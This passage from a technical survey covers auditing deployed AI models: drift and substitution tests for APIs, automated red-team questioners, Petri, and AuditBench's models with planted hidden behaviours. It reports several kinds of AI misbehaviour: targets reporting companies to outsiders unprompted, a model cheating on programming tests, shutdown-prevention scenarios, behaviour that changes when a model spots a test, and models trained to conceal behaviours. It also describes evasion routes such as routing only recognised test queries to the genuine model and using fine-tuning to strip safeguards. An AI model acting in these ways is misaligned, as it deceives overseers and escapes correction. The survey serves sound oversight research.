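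An auditor with only query access can watch for changes in a deployed model by saving its answers and comparing new ones with them. But language models usually have some randomness in their answers, so two batches differ even when the model hasn't changed.

### A discriminator as a statistical test

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, use a discriminator to decide whether two samples come from the same distribution. Suppose an auditor has equal numbers of answers from March and June, all to the same kinds of prompt. The auditor labels the March answers 0 and the June answers 1, shuffles them, and splits them into a training set and a test set. The auditor then trains a classifier to predict the labels on the training set and measures its accuracy on the test set. If the target hasn't changed, the labels are arbitrary and the accuracy should be close to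 50%. The auditor needs a separate test set because a flexible network can memorise its training answers and score well on them even if the target hasn't changed.

If the model has not changed, the discriminator's accuracy on $n$ held-out answers varies around ½ with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. For 1,000 answers this is 0.0158, so an accuracy of 54% is $0.04/0.0158\approx2.5$ standard deviations above chance. An accuracy at least this high would occur by luck about 0.6% of the time.

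The accuracy also measures the size of the change. The best possible discriminator always picks the source in which an answer is more common. If $p$ and $q$ are the old and new distributions, its accuracy is

$$\frac12\sum_x\max(p(x),q(x))=\frac12+\frac12\,\mathrm{TV}(p,q),$$

where the total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\frac12\sum_x|p(x)-q(x)|$, is the largest change in frequency that any set of answers has undergone. An accuracy of 54% suggests a distance of about 0.08, so some kind of answer has become roughly eight percentage points more or less common. The true distance may well be larger, because a trained discriminator rarely reaches the optimum.

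Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried the test on papers from a machine-learning conference, with between 138 and 394 held-out examples. A small network with 20 hidden units distinguished papers on different subjects in every run of all five comparisons. When both samples covered the same subject, it raised a false alarm in 0.2% of runs. An auditor can also read the answers that the discriminator classified most confidently to see what has changed. However, a slightly compressed model would produce a much smaller difference than a change of subject does. The method also uses part of the data for training. A more flexible classifier may find subtler differences, but it needs more training answers, which leaves fewer for the test.

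### Why rare changes escape

Suppose an update makes the target insert an advertisement into 1% of its answers and leaves the rest alone. The total variation distance is 0.01, so even a perfect discriminator is right only 50.5% of the time. For a discriminator with accuracy $\tfrac12+\epsilon$, Lopez-Paz and Oquab give the approximate chance of detection as

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{n}-z_\alpha/2}{\sqrt{1/4-\epsilon^2}}\right),$$

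where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a false-alarm rate of 5%. The chance is one half when the numerator is zero, which gives $n=(1.645/0.01)^2$, or about 27,000 held-out answers. By the rule of three, someone who simply read 300 random new answers would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one advertisement. Reading works here because an advertisement is recognisable on sight. It wouldn't work for answers that had become slightly less accurate.

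The accuracy test needs so many answers because it gives a near-certain guess the same weight as an uncertain one. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) instead builds its statistic from the discriminator's probabilities, which hold more information. The odds $D/(1-D)$ equal the ratio of the two distributions up to a known constant, so the resulting test approximates the likelihood-ratio test, which is the most powerful test when both distributions are known.

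A crude version shows how much this can reduce the number of answers needed. The auditor counts only the answers that the discriminator is almost sure about. If nothing had changed, each of these would be equally likely to be old or new, so the probability that five were all new would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. To have an even chance of finding five advertisements, the auditor needs about 940 answers, half of them new, instead of 27,000. However, the discriminator must first have seen enough advertisements in training to recognise them, and they are just as rare in the training data.

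### Checking every day without constant false alarms

A 5% false-alarm rate is reasonable for a test that an auditor runs once, but if the auditor runs it daily on fresh data, the chance of at least one false alarm within two weeks is 51%. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured this problem in systems that evaluate language models. A common monitoring rule compares a rolling window of recent results with a baseline after every observation. On streams without drift, this rule raised a false alarm 75% of the time with one data set and 67% with another.

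Dividing the 5% by the number of planned tests would control the errors, but the auditor would have to fix that number in advance. With daily tests for a year, the auditor could also report a change only if one day's p-value fell below 0.00014. Sequential tests avoid both problems and are easiest to understand as bets.

Start with one unit of money. A program picks an old or a new answer at random, and the discriminator guesses which it is. The auditor stakes a fraction $\lambda$ of the money at even odds on the guess being right. After $t$ guesses the money is

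$$M_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}(1+\lambda s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is 1 for a right guess and −1 for a wrong one. If the target hasn't changed, the guesses are right half the time and the bet is fair, so the expected amount stays at 1. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of the money *ever* reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can look after every answer and raise the alarm as soon as $M_t$ reaches 20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% over the whole period. Statisticians call such a quantity an e-process, and *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes* (2026) states the general rule, which is to stop once $M_t\geq1/\alpha$ for a permitted error rate $\alpha$.

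With a discriminator that is right 54% of the time and a stake of 8%, the money grows by about 0.32% per guess and takes roughly 940 guesses to reach 20. A single test with a fixed sample needs about 960 answers for an 80% chance of detecting the same change, so the auditor can check continuously here without needing many more answers. If the discriminator is right only 51% of the time, however, a stake of 8% loses money in the long run, and the auditor has to bet less.

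A change also takes longer to detect if it starts late. After 1,000 guesses without a change, the money has typically shrunk to about 0.04, and detection takes about twice as long. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) points to e-detectors, a variant designed for changes that begin partway through. It also notes that these methods remain valid when the auditor chooses the next query based on earlier answers, which ordinary p-values do not allow.

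*Who Drifted* tested an e-process on the same streams as the rolling test. The e-process kept false alarms within the chosen limit without any calibration data and found every drift that occurred before its budget of check items ran out. Page–Hinkley, an older sequential method, also controlled false alarms once calibrated, but it missed a subtle real drift.

### Which model is this company serving?

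Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, and many companies sell access to the models through APIs. In *Model Equality Testing*, an early large test of these commercial services, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared answers from the APIs with answers from Meta's published weights.

The test uses a fixed measure of similarity instead of a trained discriminator, because training one would have used up some of the only 250 answers available per test. The measure is the number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token (a word or part of a word). The test statistic is the average similarity among the old answers, plus that among the new ones, minus twice the average similarity between old and new answers. If two old answers agree at 12 positions on average, two new ones at 14, and an old and a new one at 11, the statistic is $12+14-22=4$. The auditor can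 then shuffle the answers between the two samples many times to see how often chance alone gives a value at least that large.

In simulations with ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected compressed or watermarked models with a median power of 77.4%. It was much weaker at distinguishing 32-bit from 16-bit weights. It also detected when a model had been fine-tuned on computer code by examining the model's continuations of Wikipedia passages, which suggests that an auditor doesn't have to guess which subject a change affects.

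An endpoint is one model as served by one company. In the summer of 2024, 11 of the 31 endpoints failed. Every endpoint run by Perplexity failed, and one of them was about as far from the genuine Llama model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested, and all of its endpoints passed. Gao and colleagues state that no company saw the results before publication.

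A failed test doesn't mean a company cheated or even that its model was worse. On coding problems, the measured distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

### Cheaper tests for continuous use

Testing one endpoint every hour with Gao's method would cost $146 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. LT, the method introduced in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), would cost 14 cents. It sends the letter "x", requests one token and records the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Almost any change to the model's weights shifts these numbers a little. They also vary between identical requests, because servers batch requests and spread them over different machines, so LT compares averages over repeated requests.

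To test LT, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 slightly altered versions of five open models, some by a single step of fine-tuning. LT had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Gao's test and 0.878 for a quiz of 100 algebra questions. The confidence intervals for LT and the quiz overlap, so LT's clear advantage over the quiz is its lower price. Running the quiz hourly would cost $332 a year.

Chauvin and colleagues then followed 189 endpoints for over four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. No one has confirmed these changes. Of the four companies they contacted about earlier suspicions, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, although one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 was probably trivial, because the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same.

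LT's main limitation is that it needs log probabilities, which are returned by only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models. B3IT, a method from the 2026 paper by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, works without them. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely continuation. At temperature zero, a model should always choose the most likely token, so an ordinary prompt gives the same first token every time, and a small change to the weights rarely alters it. With a tied prompt, rounding errors make the first token vary between requests. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and only one of the two tokens still appears.

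To find tied prompts, the auditor sends short random prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. This worked for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. The auditor then records 50 answers to each of five tied prompts and later compares them with three new answers per prompt. Three answers to one prompt are not enough, because two equally likely tokens will produce three identical answers a quarter of the time. B3IT therefore averages over the prompts.

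Chauvin and colleagues used B3IT to monitor 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight changes that lasted at least four days. Together AI's public changelog confirms one, in which the company redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. Two others may correspond to another entry in the same log. This is better evidence than LT's field results, but the other five changes have no outside support, and nobody knows how many changes the method missed.

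*You've Changed* (2025) compares the distributions of simple features in longer texts, such as word count and the share of long words, and finds that these distributions are enough to distinguish between the language models it examined.

### Partial substitution

Resellers of access to many models have a direct incentive to cheat by answering with a cheaper model. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask the reseller's endpoint to make five trivial choices, such as picking a number at random, 50 times each. Models have strong and differing preferences in such choices. A chi-squared test compares the answers to each question with 1,000 stored answers from the genuine model. The method, distributional fingerprint auditing (DFA), then combines the five p-values through

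$$T=\frac15\sum_{j=1}^{5}\tan\!\big[\pi(\tfrac12-p_j)\big],$$

which lets one very small p-value dominate. If one question gives 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.005, so four uninformative questions do not hide a revealing one.

For four claimed models, DFA made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time. This average covers 15 substitutes and only one honest endpoint for each claimed model, so a test that detected every substitute but wrongly flagged 8% of honest endpoints would also score 99.5%. Changes in settings, such as a different system prompt, can also make an honest endpoint fail the test.

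A reseller can make detection harder by substituting the cheaper model in only some requests, which brings back the problem of rare changes. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) therefore score each answer separately. They run the claimed model themselves and calculate how many standard deviations an answer's surprise under that model is above or below the surprise expected of the model's own answers. Honest settings, such as a higher temperature, tend to shift the scores of a whole batch. They therefore first find the temperature at which the scores average zero, then count the answers that still score above 3. For short answers from one model, an endpoint fails if more than 7 of 200 exceed this limit. They set the limit by simulating many honest configurations.

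The method's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 ordinary endpoints assumed to be honest. When a substitute supplied 10% of the answers, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Gao's test, adapted and recalibrated to tolerate the same honest configurations, never reached that detection rate in the settings compared. But the study's own method had a serious weakness on long answers, where it detected an earlier release of the same model, as served by its developer, at most 7% of the time, even when that release supplied a quarter of the answers.

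The table lists what each method needs and costs. The detection figures come from different tests, so they don't rank the methods.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Cost | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text, reference answers | Under $1 per audit | Median power of 77.4% for compressed or watermarked models |
| LT | Log probabilities | $0.14 a year, hourly | AUC of 0.915 for small changes |
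| B3IT | First word of each answer | $2.20 a year, hourly | AUC of 0.90 for small changes |
| DFA | Text, reference answers | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit | Over 99.5% correct for four claimed models |
| API-TAIL | Text, claimed model's weights | Under $0.16 per audit, plus 2 to 8 minutes on a graphics processor | Power of at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings with 10% substitution |

A company that wants to deceive the auditor can recognise the test queries and send only those to the genuine model. An hourly request consisting of the letter "x" is easy to spot. API-TAIL's queries are harder to recognise because they are natural prompts, including real users' conversations. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao's test to three unofficial resellers and found answers that differed from the official models'. It warns that passing the test does not prove that a company serves the genuine model,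 because the test covers only the sampled answers.

Most of these methods show that something has changed, but not what changed or whether it matters. LT and B3IT can flag new graphics processors as readily as a new model. Because they cost little, an auditor can use them to decide when to repeat the expensive tests for discrimination or failures.

### Comparing two image generators

If the target generates images, the auditor will want to know what kinds of image it has gained or lost. *Cross-GAN Auditing* (Olson, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares a trained reference GAN with a trained "client" GAN under examination, without using labelled data. It sorts visual attributes into those that both GANs can produce, those that only the client can produce (novel) and those that only the reference can produce (missing). A discriminator's accuracy would combine all these differences into one number.

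They also built a known-answer control, a version of the CelebA photographs without glasses, ties or smiles. An audit of a GAN trained on these photographs, with a GAN trained on the full collection as its reference, should list all three attributes as missing. The method therefore complements the birthday test for mode collapse, which can show that a generator repeats itself but not what it leaves out. Because glasses and smiles are easy to see and name, success on this control is weaker evidence that the method can find subtle attributes. The method also requires access to both GANs, and an outside auditor of a commercial image service usually has only its pictures. The auditor can still train a discriminator to tell old pictures from new ones and inspect those it separates most confidently.

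### When the inputs change instead

A target can become unreliable without any change to its weights if it starts to receive inputs unlike its training data, for example after a hospital buys a new scanner. The classifier two-sample test can detect this change in a batch of inputs by comparing training images with recent ones, instead of old answers with new ones. It can't determine whether one particular scan is unfamiliar, but an operator can use a GAN trained on familiar images for that.

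The discriminator's output is a poor guide, although it is the obvious score to use. The formula for the optimal discriminator, $p/(p+q)$, is undefined for an image that never appears in the real data or the generator's output. The network will still return a number for a scan from the new machine, but its training does not determine what that number should be.

A better-founded approach asks whether the generator can reproduce the input. The detector searches for the latent code $z$ whose image is closest to the input $x$, then computes a score such as

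$$A(x)=(1-\lambda)\,\|x-G(z)\|+\lambda\,\|h(x)-h(G(z))\|,$$

where $h$ gives the activations in one of the discriminator's hidden layers and $\lambda$ sets their weight. A generator trained on healthy retinas should be unable to draw a diseased one, so the score should be high. The operator sets the alarm threshold from familiar images that the GAN did not train on, for instance at the level that 1% of them exceed. The search takes many gradient steps per image, but an encoder can supply the code in one pass.

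Earlier results give reasons to doubt such scores. ABELE's autoencoder reproduced new colour images much less accurately than its training images, so a threshold based on the training images could raise an alarm for ordinary new ones. A detector can also miss the most important part of an image, such as a small lesion, because it hardly affects the average pixel error. An adversarial example would barely change the first term either. Mode collapse can cause false alarms, because familiar kinds of image that the generator can't produce will look unfamiliar.

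As with the test for songs in training data, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when the inputs it looks for are rare. Even when an alarm is correct, the target may still be right about that scan, and it may be wrong about a scan with a normal score.

Operators can use known-answer controls to measure how well a detector works for a given kind of unfamiliarity. They train the GAN without one class of image, or without scans from one hospital, and count how many of the omitted images the detector flags. The test is too easy if the omitted images look very different from the rest. The informative controls are the omitted images that most resemble familiar ones but that the target model gets wrong.

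## Trained questioners and auditing agents for language models

A test that flags a change in a language model doesn't show what the model now gets wrong. Finding out requires questioning the model, and there are far too many possible questions to try them all. Since 2022, researchers have given much of this work to a second language model, the questioner, which writes prompts meant to make the target model misbehave. The questioner has the same role as a generator in a search for misclassified images, but it has to learn differently.

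### Why the GAN recipe fails on text

Gradients can pass from a target back to an image generator because a pixel can move from 0.500 to 0.501, and the gradient shows whether that helps. A word can't be changed by a small amount in this way. The questioner, a language model, calculates a probability for each possible next token, then draws one at random. Suppose it gives "doctor" 60% and "nurse" 40%, and draws "doctor". Raising the 60% to 60.1% almost never changes the draw, so the target receives the same prompt and the questioner gets no gradient.

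Reinforcement learning gets around this by adjusting how likely the questioner is to write each prompt. Let $\pi_\phi(x)$ be the probability that a questioner with weights $\phi$ writes the prompt $x$, and let $R(x)$ be the reward that the prompt earns. Then

$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\phi}[R(x)]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\phi}\big[R(x)\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(x)\big].$$

The right-hand side contains only the questioner's gradient. The reward is a plain number, so query access to the target is enough to train the questioner.

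The training program usually subtracts the average reward first. If four prompts receive rewards of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is 0.3, so training makes the first prompt more likely, with a weight of 0.6, and each of the others less likely, with a weight of 0.2. If all four rewards are zero, the questioner learns nothing from them. A single reward per prompt also doesn't show which word made the difference, so the questioner needs many queries to learn.

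### The questioner, the target and the judge

The reward usually comes from a third model, the judge. The questioner writes a prompt $x$, the target answers with $y$, and the judge scores how strongly the answer shows the behaviour that the auditor is looking for. The questioner then updates its weights and the loop repeats, while the target stays frozen. A reward that also asks for variety and realism has the general form

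$$R(x,y)=J(x,y)+\lambda_1N(x)+\lambda_2\log p_0(x).$$

Here $J$ is the judge's score, $N$ measures how much the prompt differs from earlier ones, and $p_0(x)$ is the probability that an ordinary language model assigns to the prompt, which is tiny for gibberish. Systems calculate the last two terms differently, and some leave them out.

An invented example shows what happens without the variety term. A target gives dangerous advice in answer to 60% of questions about medication, 50% of questions about electrical repairs and 10% of questions about cooking. A questioner rewarded only for eliciting dangerous advice does best by asking about medication every time, so the auditor never learns that the target gives dangerous advice about electrical repairs almost as often.

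Adding a bonus of $\lambda$ times the entropy of the mix of topics encourages variety, because entropy is highest when the questioner asks about all topics equally often. If topic $i$ succeeds at rate $s_i$, the best share for it is proportional to $e^{s_i/\lambda}$. With $\lambda=0.2$, the questioner uses 59% of its prompts on medication, 36% on electrical repairs and 5% on cooking. It covers all three topics and succeeds 54% of the time, six percentage points less than without the bonus.

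*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) observed this drift in practice. The paper trained a population of questioners, which tended to switch to topics that were easier to attack when their attacks on a topic rarely succeeded. This resembles mode collapse in a GAN and reduces coverage in the same way.

A real auditor has no complete list of topics, so it must measure novelty from the text, for instance by counting shared words. A questioner can score high on such a measure by rewording one question a hundred times, so a high novelty score doesn't prove good coverage of the topics.

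### The first automated questioners

Developers used to pay people to write test questions by hand, which limited the number and variety of questions. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a language model to write the questions instead. They tested a chatbot with 280 billion parameters and used a classifier trained to detect offensive text to check its replies. The search found tens of thousands of offensive replies, though a count from a search for failures is not a failure rate. They tried several kinds of questioner, from a model that simply received an instruction to one trained by reinforcement learning, and these differed in the variety and difficulty of their questions.

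Later work trained questioners to vary their prompts. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) rewards the questioner for trying new kinds of prompt. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) aims for both variety and success, and uses a program to generate the rewards so that a person doesn't have to write each one.

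The curiosity-driven questioner also shows how this kind of training can go wrong. One of its listed successes is a question about how to find out if a cat is a good friend. The target, a chat version of Llama 2, politely replied that cats can't be friends because they are not sentient. The judge gave this reply a toxicity probability of 0.9871. The reply is silly but hardly toxic, so the questioner had found a mistake by the judge.

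None of the human participants in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* elicited a reply that scored above 0.5, which the paper takes as evidence for the strength of automatic methods. But the people were presumably trying to get toxic replies, while the questioner was trained to get high scores, so some of its advantage may come from prompts like the one about the cat.

### Investigator agents

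The questioners described so far look for anything that a judge dislikes. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, start from a chosen behaviour, such as a particular false statement, and look for prompts that lead to it. They treat this as a problem of inference. Given that the target wrote $y$, which prompts $x$ probably came before it? By Bayes' rule,

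$$p(x\mid y)\propto p(x)\,p_{\text{target}}(y\mid x).$$

The first factor favours prompts that people might plausibly write, and the second favours prompts that tend to lead to $y$. Suppose an ordinary question has a probability of one in a million and leads to $y$ 1% of the time, while a strange one has a probability of one in a billion and always leads to $y$. The formula then makes the ordinary question ten times as probable as the strange one. Sampling from the whole distribution, instead of taking only the most probable prompt, also gives more varied prompts.

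*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* describes two main stages of training. The investigator, a reverse model, first learns to predict prompts from behaviours. Reinforcement learning then makes its prompts more likely to produce the target behaviour, and a further step makes them more varied. Training takes a lot of compute, but afterwards the investigator can propose prompts for a new behaviour without another search. Li and colleagues call this amortized inference because the computation done in training is spread over many later uses.

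Rare behaviours are a problem for any such training. If a prompt triggers a behaviour once in 10,000 answers, there is a 99% chance that the behaviour won't appear in a sample of 100. For a better prompt that triggers it once in 1,000 answers, the chance is still about 90%. The reward is then usually zero for both prompts, so it gives the questioner no signal about which is better.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, deals with this through what it calls the propensity bound, or PRBO. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, its researchers explain that they sample from a separate proposal model, which gives a smoother reward. The standard bound of this type is

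$$\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[s(y)]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\log p(y\mid x)-\log q(y\mid x)+\log s(y)\big],$$

where $p$ is the target, $q$ the proposal model, and $s(y)$ a score between 0 and 1 for how far the answer shows the behaviour. The proposal model writes answers that do show it, and the right-hand side measures how likely the target was to write them itself. With an ideal proposal model, the two sides are equal. The bound for the better prompt is then higher by $\log 10$, or 2.3, so the questioner gets a useful signal even if the target never misbehaves during training.

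The bound applies to one prompt at a time and doesn't measure how often users write such prompts, so it can't give the overall failure rate in use. It also requires the probability that the target assigns to an answer written by another model, which commercial services seldom provide. Transluce says in its summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page that it used reinforcement learning to train agents to write realistic prompts for open-weight models, including versions of Llama and Qwen. Anyone can compute the probabilities for those models.

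### Petri and Bloom

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) presents an open-source auditing tool that uses its auditor and judge models without further training. The auditor is a general-purpose language model with a long set of instructions. Researchers start by writing a seed, a short description of a scenario and of what to look for. In one seed, the auditor poses as a hospital administrator and gives the target a chance to switch off a monitoring system.

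The auditor then plays every role in the conversation except the target's. According to Anthropic, it can send messages, set the target's standing instructions, invent software tools, make up the tools' results, write the opening of the target's answer, return to an earlier point in the conversation, and end the conversation. The judge reads the finished transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user. People read the transcripts with the most interesting scores and revise the seeds.

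The auditor's instructions took a lot of work. Early versions asked leading questions or gave up after one refusal, and some pressured the target into behaviour that would be interesting only if it arose naturally. Current models are also poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, so an audit's coverage depends heavily on the seeds that people write. Petri began with 111 seeds, and Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* now lists over 170.

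Anthropic ran the first 111 seeds on 14 models. Some targets, acting as agents inside invented companies, reported apparent wrongdoing to outsiders on their own initiative. To learn why, the researchers changed one feature of the scenario at a time. Targets sometimes still tried to report a company when the documents explicitly described its conduct as harmless, as when it dumped clean water into the ocean. This suggests that they were responding partly to narrative cues. These follow-up tests make the finding much more useful than a high score from the judge alone.

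The scores have little absolute meaning and can only be used to compare targets on the same seeds, because many seeds aren't designed to elicit the behaviour being scored. In the first release, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the best results on most dimensions. Anthropic made the tool, wrote most of the seeds and tuned the judge's instructions for one of its own models, so an outside check on that ranking would be welcome. When it later announced Petri 3.0, Anthropic said it had handed development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that others would see the results as neutral.

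Petri 3.0 also works with Bloom, another open-source tool from Anthropic. Petri covers many behaviours, while Bloom examines one chosen behaviour in much more depth by generating a set of tests from a seed. According to *AuditBench*, a 2026 benchmark described below, Bloom's developers validated it on only a small number of models with known behaviours.

### When the judge is wrong

All these systems depend on an automated judge, because nobody can read thousands of long conversations. Suppose that the target misbehaves in 1% of its answers. The judge catches 90% of these but also flags 2% of the harmless answers. It then flags 0.9% + 1.98% = 2.88% of all answers, and less than a third of the flags are correct. An auditor who knows the judge's error rates can correct for this with

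$$\hat p=\frac{f-u}{t-u},$$

where $f$ is the share of answers flagged, $t$ the share of bad answers that the judge catches and $u$ the share of harmless ones that it flags. Here $(0.0288-0.02)/(0.9-0.02)=0.01$, the true rate. To measure $t$ and $u$, people have to read a random sample of the conversations, including some that the judge passed.

The correction fails when the questioner is trained against the judge. Training moves the questioner's prompts towards cases the judge gets wrong, so a false-positive rate measured on ordinary conversations will be too low. The auditor should measure the errors on the questioner's own prompts and use a second judge that was not used in training. This is less of a problem for Petri because its auditor gets no reward from the judge, but researchers can produce the same effect if they keep revising the seed instructions to raise the scores.

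Petri's developers measured how far judges agree by using five models as both auditors and judges, in all 25 combinations. When the same judge scored transcripts twice, its two sets of scores typically correlated at only 0.75 to 0.85. One judge, o4-mini, tended to give either a 1 or a 10 and underrated worrying transcripts. GPT-5 rated three OpenAI targets as less misaligned than the other judges did, but agreed more closely with those judges about other companies' models. Anthropic calls this slight evidence of bias towards a judge's own model family. Anyone comparing different companies' models should therefore not rely on a judge made by one of those companies.

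Judges sometimes marked a transcript as misaligned, contrary to the rules, because they found something else in it to flag. Adding spare categories to the instructions for such cases reduced the problem. Instructing judges to quote the relevant passages before writing their summaries also reduced invented details.

### How realistic the situations are

A target that recognises a test may behave differently from usual, and Petri's conversations contain many clues that they are tests. Compared with messages from real users, the auditor's messages use "curious" 233 times as often and contain 5.8 times as many questions. In one scenario, the messages were dated 2024, which a more recently trained target could recognise as impossible.

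Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes clues in the environment, such as a badly simulated tool, from clues in the task itself, such as unusual access to secret files. Auditors can usually remove the first kind, but the second is often the point of the test. Petri 2.0 added more detailed seeds and a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for rewriting. Together, these changes reduced by a median of 47.3% the rate at which Claude models voiced awareness of being tested. This measure excludes unspoken awareness, so the true reduction could be smaller. The rewritten seeds also buried the opportunity to misbehave deeper in ordinary material, and some targets missed it. A good score on such a test may therefore mean only that the target didn't notice the opportunity.

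*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) uses a better measure of realism that doesn't depend on the target's statements. A judge sees one transcript from an audit and one from real use, and picks the one it thinks is the test. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks wrongly, so it would be 50% if audits were indistinguishable from real use. The judge plays the same role as a GAN's discriminator, but neither side trains on the result.

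Kissane and colleagues tested 50 audits in which the target had to repair software that could not pass its tests without cheating. The win rate was 4.6% with the standard auditor and 32.8% when the auditor built its scenarios from real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated about equally often in both versions. Perhaps it was not adjusting its behaviour to the audit, or perhaps even the audits with the higher win rate were not convincing enough to fool it.

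Real material helped much less when the scenario was strange. In an audit where the target could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero. A more detailed seed raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real material brought it to 19.3%. The judge also tended to mistake genuine conversations for tests when they contained harmful requests, so a low win rate can reflect a conversation's subject as well as its artificiality. The comparison sets had only 25 to 30 real transcripts, and one set came entirely from the first author's own work.

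Realistic prompts alone don't seem to be enough to make an audit realistic; the conversation as a whole still has to make sense. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports a generator whose individual prompts were hard to tell from real ones, but giving it to a Petri auditor did not make the audits more realistic. Dish, a Petri add-on, instead runs the target with the system prompt and surrounding software it has in real use.

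The simulation also varies between runs because, as *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out, the auditor makes up a new environment each time. If a target misbehaves in three runs out of ten, some of the difference between runs may come from the auditor. To test whether one detail matters, the auditor needs to keep everything else the same.

### Models with planted behaviours

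Known-answer controls can show how often an auditing agent finds a hidden behaviour that is present. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 such control models, built from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

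The 56 target models cover 14 behaviours, each planted in two ways and hidden in two ways. Some models trained on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked, which would make the test too easy. So an automated questioner tried to extract confessions, another model rewrote the answers to remove the confessions, and the targets trained on the rewritten versions. Half of the targets also trained on the original confessions as examples of what to avoid.

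In *AuditBench*, only the targets had adversarial training. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, worked from instructions alone. It could chat with the target and use one extra tool at a time, and it ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if a language-model judge decided that any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times per target with each tool.

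| What the agent had besides chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Texts for the target to continue, from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Simulated user messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Openings for the target's answers, from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Activations steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

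The helper model made the difference because it wrote many varied prompts. In two thirds of the runs without the helper, the agent never tried the text-continuation tool. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, where a tool may produce good evidence that the agent fails to collect or misunderstands. One target had been trained to cheat on programming tests. A tool that reads the network's activations pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

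Tools that read or alter the target's activations did worse overall than the best tools that only send it text, but they can still help. On the targets that were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The best text-only tools also require the auditor to control how the service formats the input, which an ordinary chat window does not allow.

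The results depended heavily on how the target had been trained to have the behaviour. Text continuation succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, probably because continuing a document resembles their training. For models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, the average success rate across all tools was only 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which kind of target is most like a commercial model with an accidental fault. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow extra training of this kind may leave unusually clear traces.

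Petri's transcripts made the agent slightly worse overall. It identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs with the transcripts, compared with 60 without them, although it identified excessive deference to users in 41 runs, compared with 17. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the target about a third as many questions of their own, and many of those questions followed up ideas from the summaries. The standard seeds mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, so they direct attention away from milder faults.

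These success rates don't measure false alarms. Every target has a planted behaviour, and the agent must always make ten guesses, so it would report ten faults even in a model that had none. Even a successful run will usually include several wrong guesses. An auditor using such an agent on a real model should treat each guess as a hypothesis to test separately.

Auditing can work better with several agents than with one. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an earlier agent from Anthropic that tended to fixate on its first ideas. In an auditing game with a hidden objective, it succeeded 13% of the time. The rate rose to 42% when an outer loop combined the findings of many agents run in parallel.

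### Audits of fine-tuned models

False alarms matter more when an audit decides whether a customer can use a model. Several companies let customers fine-tune their language models, and some customers use fine-tuning to remove the safeguards. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an agent built to catch these customers before the fine-tuned model goes into use. The agent gives each fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

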